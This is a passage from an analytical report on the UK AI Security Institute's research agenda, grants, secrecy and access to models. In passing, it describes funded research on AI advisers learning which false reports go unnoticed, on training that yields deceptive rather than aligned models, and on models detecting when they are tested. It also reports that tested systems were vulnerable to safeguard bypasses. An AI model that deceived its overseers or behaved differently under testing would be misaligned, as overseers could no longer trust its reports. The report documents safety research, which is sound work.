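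New partners had by then raised the money available to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The original £15 million was therefore large for the field, though the fund's grants cover more than one year.

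The institute also helped to write the proposals it was choosing between. Each shortlisted team worked for about a month with a sponsor, an institute researcher who advised on methods, risks and budgets. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors could not sit on the final panel, a rule meant to stop them favouring their own teams. For an economist or a physicist new to AI safety, a month with someone who knew the problem may have been more useful than the published list.

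Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues won a grant from the institute for an economics project. They plan to study how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and the trade-offs this creates. The institute had recommended papers by Bergemann and Morris as starting points for two of its four economics topics, though this does not prove that the recommendations prompted them to apply.

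They will also study what they call memory design. A developer can delete a conversation from an AI system's memory, which gives the people who set the rules a new option. Economists have rarely needed to consider it because human advisers can't commit to forgetting. For instance, an AI adviser that could not remember which of its past reports people had checked would find it harder to learn which false reports go unnoticed.

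Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but which of many possible solutions they will reach is hard to predict. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed one whose behaviour is meant to follow a known probability distribution. The project will test it on larger models and check whether changing the models' internal design speeds up training. It will also examine whether this predictability could let developers steer training towards a complex, aligned solution and away from a simpler, misaligned one.

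That last question closely matches one in the learning theory list, where UK AISI asked which optimisers make helpful or deceptive behaviour more likely. Much of the rest of that list is ordinary machine learning research, such as why particular batch sizes and learning rates work better than others. The answers could matter for safety, but a learning theorist might have studied these questions anyway.

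LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, won a grant for an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio is also an expert adviser to the fund. The rules required reviewers to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but the February announcement does not explain how they handled this one.

The institute named mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the 60 projects' fields but didn't say how many projects belong to each, so it is unclear from the published examples whether the theoretical half of the list attracted as much good work as the empirical half. Theorists may also have found the timetable awkward, since the institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and up to two years for the rest. The timetable was evidently flexible, as the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, received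 two years of British government funding for five researchers, who will study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them.

In February the institute said that the next round would open in summer 2026. It later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The website also puts the first round's awards at more than £27 million, which the February announcement had given as the total available. If the later figure is right, the average grant was about £450,000 and the coalition had already committed the money it had announced. The research areas remain online, but someone who now solves one of the problems on paper has no round to apply to.

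### Advice for developers

On 12 October 2026 the institute published "Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development", a post addressed to the companies that build the most advanced models. UK AISI describes the post as its view of the challenges these companies face, the technical practices they need most urgently, and how it will work with industry and others to develop those practices. The word "towards" in the title and the promise to develop the practices jointly suggest that they were not finished.

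The institute had advised developers before. In February 2025 it proposed principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, and that May it published an example safety case for such safeguards. Both explained how to show that a protection works. By October 2026 it was advising companies on a wider problem, a kind of failure it had also experienced in the incident during its own cyber testing. On 1 October it reported on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

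The institute also depended on AI companies' cooperation. The Indian Express reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In September the institute said Anthropic had told it that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. On the day of the best-practice post, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

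Narayan's speech that day contained firmer measures. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the government intends to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the identification, reporting and review of serious AI incidents. A bill can create duties, unlike the institute's technical advice, which was published separately and is not binding.

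### How far the form followed the reader

The institute changed its wording most clearly on the problem of rewarding behaviour that people cannot judge. In March 2025 it put the problem to recruits as a single question. In the agenda it asked for a training process in which honesty is the best strategy, with a proof. Three months later it asked economists under what assumptions debate would fail, and learning theorists how to tell whether training had stopped short of the best solution.

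These would count as restatements under the test this comparison applies to outside lists. A method that rewarded the right behaviour would answer the March question, but the alignment team would still lack its proof. An economist could answer the August question by finding the exact conditions under which debate fails, without aligning any system. The institute's purpose had not visibly changed, and it had divided one problem into parts that different people could solve. Some of the eleven "restated" verdicts on earlier lists may likewise reflect a change of readers more than a disagreement about what matters.

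The amount of detail varied even when the institute wrote for the same kind of reader, however. In March it gave grant applicants a few lines per topic, and in August it gave them pages of questions. In the August list, the learning theory part is more than twice as long as the economics part. The learning theory part separates established problems from those on which the institute knew of no earlier work, and its first three topics contain 26 questions. The institute warned applicants not to take length as a sign of importance, explaining that much of the difference came from which areas its staff and their collaborators had already worked on.

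## Why does a government body's agenda take a different form?

The institute changed the form of its lists to suit their readers, but its agenda also differs in form from most lists by companies, academics and funders. The agenda's parts largely match the institute's own teams, and it covers harms before methods. The institute names only two outside papers by author, withholds one risk domain and ranks none of its problems. It also refers repeatedly to partners in government and industry.

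At least six features of the agenda's circumstances could explain its form: its readers, the secrecy of some of the work, the institute's reliance on companies for access to models, its answerability to ministers, its need for recruits, and its policy of choosing work that suits a state-backed body. Government authorship alone is too broad an explanation, because governments and the documents they fund vary. If one of the six explanations is right, other organisations that share that feature should write in a similar way.

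### Another list with a government behind it

Singapore provides the closest comparison. Its government brought researchers together in April 2025, ten days before the institute's agenda came out, to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and did so again in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) is the updated list. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They came from AI companies, universities, civil society and government institutes, including the British one, but gave their own views, not their employers'. Officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority sat on the steering committee and helped to run the secretariat. Dan Hendrycks and Ben Bucknall, who had each led or co-led an earlier list, also took part.

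The main part of the Singapore list follows the stages at which people can prevent or limit harm: assessing risks, developing safer systems, controlling systems in use, and making society more resilient. The 2025 edition covered only the first three. The later edition added resilience as a separate stage because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

The Singapore list also cites far more research than the institute's agenda. One of its paragraphs, on benchmarks, cites 11 papers. A government-backed list can therefore include full academic references if researchers write it.

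| Document | Written by | Arranged by | Priorities among the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's agenda, 2025 | Government staff | Risks, measurement, solutions | None given |
| The institute's Alignment Project list, 2025 | Government staff | Academic discipline | None given |
| Casper and Mindermann, 2026 | Researchers and officials from 13 countries | Stage of protection | Some picked out as critical |
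| Google DeepMind's paper, 2025 | Company staff | Areas of risk | Concentrates on two of four areas |
| Dafoe's agenda, 2018 | One academic | Subject | None given |
| Open Philanthropy's call, 2025 | A funder | Research area | Stars beside favoured areas |

The agenda's lack of a ranking has little to do with the institute being a government body. Dafoe, an academic, did not rank his questions either, while the Singapore list marks three groups of priorities as critical: misuse, open-weight models, and systems that undermine human oversight. A ranking might have been awkward for the institute, which wanted recruits for all its teams and expected its list to change with government priorities, but the institute gave no reason for omitting one.

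Google DeepMind's paper also starts from areas of risk, so putting harms first is not peculiar to governments either. Both documents mainly describe work that the organisation itself plans to do. That may also explain why the parts of the institute's agenda match its teams, since any organisation planning its own research has good reason to write a section for each group that will carry it out. We would need to know how Google DeepMind organised its staff to tell whether its paper does the same. If it does, being a government body is a poor explanation for the match.

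### Three routes to impact

The AI Security Institute expects its research to have an effect in three ways. The first, "state awareness", means keeping decision-makers informed about the most advanced AI so that they can act in the right places. Here the institute concentrates on the rest of the British government, the American government and national security partners. The second is work on "international protocols", or shared standards. The third is acting as an "independent technical partner to labs", which involves testing models, telling companies about weaknesses and sharing ways to reduce particular risks.

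At the end of November 2026 the institute was using all three routes. It had written to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from AI, and he asked it to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His office also announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered AI companies the institute's help in evaluating their models.

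These routes reach officials and companies more than the researchers who usually read open-problem lists. Officials are generally responsible for dealing with a particular kind of harm. A Home Office official can read the part on criminal misuse and skip the rest, but would struggle to use a list that sorted the same work into robustness, monitoring and oversight.

The Singapore list is a good test of this explanation because the same group arranged the same research twice. The main report arranges it by stage of protection. A shorter guide for policymakers sorts it into seven policy areas, including cyber misuse, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, and AI agents in the economy. The report covers the filtering of training data mainly under building the system, while the guide lists it under biological and chemical security, child safety and open-weight models. The main report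 would be more convenient for a researcher who works on filtering, and the guide for an official responsible for child protection.

The institute's agenda also varies from part to part. Five of its ten published parts name partners in government: cyber misuse, criminal misuse, societal resilience, human influence and safeguard analysis. The parts on autonomous systems, measurement, control and alignment do not. Both papers that the institute cites by author appear in the alignment part, whose likely readers are mostly researchers. These counts are small, and a few words in another part would change them. But the same government body wrote all ten parts, so being a government body can't explain the differences between them. The institute also arranged its Alignment Project list by academic discipline, for academics, which supports the same conclusion.

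### What the institute keeps back

The institute wrote that its work was too sensitive for it to publish "the full scope of our methods and research objectives". It published no objectives at all for dual-use science. The likely reason is that a precise list of what AI systems can't yet do to help someone make a biological weapon would show a would-be attacker which obstacles remain, and a detailed test would show which steps experts consider hardest.

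Some tests need to stay secret even when their content is harmless. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 tasks, and 30 tasks chosen at random end up in its training data. If it learns those 30 and still solves 40 per cent of the others, it will score 58 without having become more capable. This can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the internet on a vast scale. The institute published AgentHarm, but when it tests models before release, it also uses tasks that it held back.

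Secrecy clearly explains the missing details, but it is less clear why the institute published no outline of its dual-use science work, since governments discuss the subject openly. The Singapore list includes studies of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data, ways of removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, and wider screening of synthetic DNA orders. In October 2026 the British government announced £100 million for a national laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

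The institute also publishes some of its results in this field. In December 2025 it reported that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

Unlike most contributors to the Singapore list, the institute runs tests with national security partners. Even a brief outline by the institute might show which threats worry the British state and which of them it can't yet measure. That is a plausible reason for its silence, but the institute has not given it. Companies can be cautious too, as Anthropic was about outside tests of whether its models would help with weapons.

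This secrecy makes the institute harder to hold to account. Outsiders can't tell whether a withheld test is too easy, whether its graders agree, or whether the testers drew out everything the model could do. The institute's published results may also omit figures that readers need. For example, it gave an odds ratio for its virus study without the underlying success rates.

Beaumont wrote that developers keep working with the institute because its evaluations are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk". Outsiders can verify this for the tests and tools the institute has released, such as Inspect, but must take the rest on trust. Within the institute, the science of evaluations team stress-tests colleagues' claims about models and wants to be "an independent voice" on the quality of the institute's measurements. That could catch statistical mistakes, though the team works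 for the same institute as the people it checks. Security-cleared reviewers from outside the institute would be a stronger safeguard, and they would not have to publish anything dangerous.

### Access by agreement

By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to Beaumont. That November it began a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared access to data and joint publications. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere had each committed to work with the institute as part of a broader agreement with the British government. The institute says on its website that its collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' methods of developing AI.

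The institute depends on developers' consent to test their models. UK Parliament records show that MPs asked in July and October 2025 whether it would get statutory powers or binding regulatory functions, and ministers replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point where people use them. ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation* reported that by August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was willing to consider regulation to force testing before release if it would help keep the public safe. A month later the government declined to back a proposed law that would have banned the development of superintelligent AI, but was exploring narrower measures, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

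On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) warns that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests, and sanction those that refuse. She objects that Parliament had very little time to examine such broad powers, and that Britain relies on foreign models for its own cyber defence. She also cites research by the research centre GovAI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the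 United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union.

The bill had not become law by early November, when techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* still referred to it as a bill. If Parliament passes it, the government will hold the powers, but the institute may not be the body that uses them. Around the same time, a House of Commons committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. At the end of November 2026, Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent, and as far as the public record shows, the institute still couldn't compel any company to give it a model.

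Other governments can also threaten this access. In August 2026 Narayan called Britain's pre-release access to models "really, really unique", since only the United States had anything similar. Within weeks, the White House reportedly asked that new models be withheld from British testers. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* attributes this report to Politico, which cited two anonymous sources.

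It is unclear how much access the institute lost. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States, but The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. The institute confirmed only that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Narayan said in October that Britain had worked for several weeks with the American government and the companies to retain access. He added that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law might not have settled the dispute, because American companies would then have faced a British demand that conflicted with an American request.

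#### Did reliance on companies shape the questions?

The evidence is mixed on whether this reliance has made the institute avoid questions that could embarrass AI companies. The institute proposed to study loss of control inside AI companies, and it wrote that developers had so far adopted only minimal measures against it. It has since reported that every system it tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass, and it has published cyber results for named models. But the agenda contains nothing on checking whether companies keep their promises, or on what might happen if a company's leaders misused a powerful system. The reporting of the institute's safeguard results also seems to have been tactful, since the government wrote in its announcement that protection varied between companies but did not say in that passage which ones did worse.

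The critics disagree about whether the institute should itself become a regulator. The Commons committee wants a new, separate regulator that could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or ban a release. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk society should accept. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the institute to become an independent regulator, and says the government has already promised to put it on a statutory footing.

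The committee's plan would let the institute keep working closely with companies without having to punish them, but the separate regulator would have to recruit its own experts or depend on the institute's. ControlAI's plan would give legal powers to people who already know how to test the models, but companies might then tell the institute only what the law requires, and it would lose informal knowledge of how they develop their systems.

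The institute's ties to AI companies go beyond its access agreements. Several of its early leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and AI companies have helped to pay for its Alignment Project. Few other places train people to work on the most advanced models, so a testing body without such staff would probably be less competent. The Commons committee found that the institute's work depends on attracting talent. But these ties also give the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, even though it is open about them.

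Australia's institute has copied Britain's voluntary approach, according to ITPro, while the EU's AI Act requires testing. An institute has less need to present itself as a partner to companies if its government has a legal right to information. But nothing in the British agenda shows that the institute adopted this tone to protect its access. Helping companies improve their models is also one of its stated routes to impact, which could explain the tone.

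### Ministers, recruits and the state's advantages

There is unusually direct evidence that ministers influenced the agenda. Kyle announced the criminal misuse team when he renamed the institute, and three months later criminal misuse was one of the agenda's six risk domains. The UK government had also said the team would look for ways to stop people using AI to make child sexual abuse images, which the agenda mentions.

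The agenda's introduction also names the same four partners for the institute as Kyle's written statement to the UK Parliament: the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, the National Cyber Security Centre and the national security community. Both documents may simply have described existing partnerships, but Kyle had presented these to Parliament as part of the institute's new focus. The agenda opens with the government's plan for economic growth, which few researchers would choose to begin a list of open problems.

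This is good evidence about why the agenda includes some risks and why its introduction is worded as it is, but it explains much less about the half on solutions. Ministers had no obvious reason to care whether a debate between AI systems needs stability assumptions, and that question can be traced to the alignment team's own papers.

Recruitment could also have shaped the agenda. The agenda has a section for each team, so applicants can see whom they would work with and what they would do. The institute's March 2025 post for recruits has the same layout, but the Alignment Project list, written for people who would stay at their own universities or companies, does not. However, the agenda only links to the institute's hiring priorities, at the end, and we would expect more about the jobs if recruitment had been its main purpose.

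The institute's claim to choose solutions that suit a government-backed organisation fits some parts well. Few universities could study criminal misuse with the police or plan cyber tests with the National Cyber Security Centre. It fits alignment theory poorly, because mathematicians don't need a government's help to prove a theorem about debate. Canada has treated similar questions as academic work. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four university projects that the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme funded as part of the Alignment Project, at $165,000 each for one year. Two are close to objectives in the British agenda:

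- Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta will study whether further training after release can reliably correct a system's behaviour, which is close to the institute's proposal for dealing with distribution shift.
- Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, will work on estimating failure rates so low that ordinary tests would never find a failure. The institute's autonomous systems team wanted better ways to find rare behaviour of this kind.

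The Canadian programme shows that a national institute can support such research through grants to academics, without organising it around its own teams. The UK institute still has a reason to employ its own theorists, because they also advise the researchers it funds.

The agenda also omits research on verification, which fits poorly with a policy of doing what a state does best. The Singapore list includes hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing confidential information. In October 2026 Narayan suggested that Britain could use its experience in chip design to build expertise in AI verification, so ministers seem not to have considered the subject unsuitable for a government.

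### Causes that overlap

The best-supported explanation is that the institute wrote for officials and companies as well as researchers. This accounts for the agenda's order, its small number of citations and much of the difference between its parts. Secrecy explains the missing details of dual-use science, and ministers' influence explains the criminal misuse domain. The state's advantages explain little beyond a few risk domains.

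Other causes are hard to separate. Recruitment, internal planning and the search for partners would all have encouraged the institute to write one part for each team. The emphasis on partnership is even harder to trace to a single cause, because ministers had asked for it, voluntary access depended on it and two of the three routes to impact could not work without it. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may eventually help to separate these causes. If companies have to cooperate by law and the next agenda still presents the institute as their technical partner, its reliance on voluntary access will look like a less important cause than it does now.
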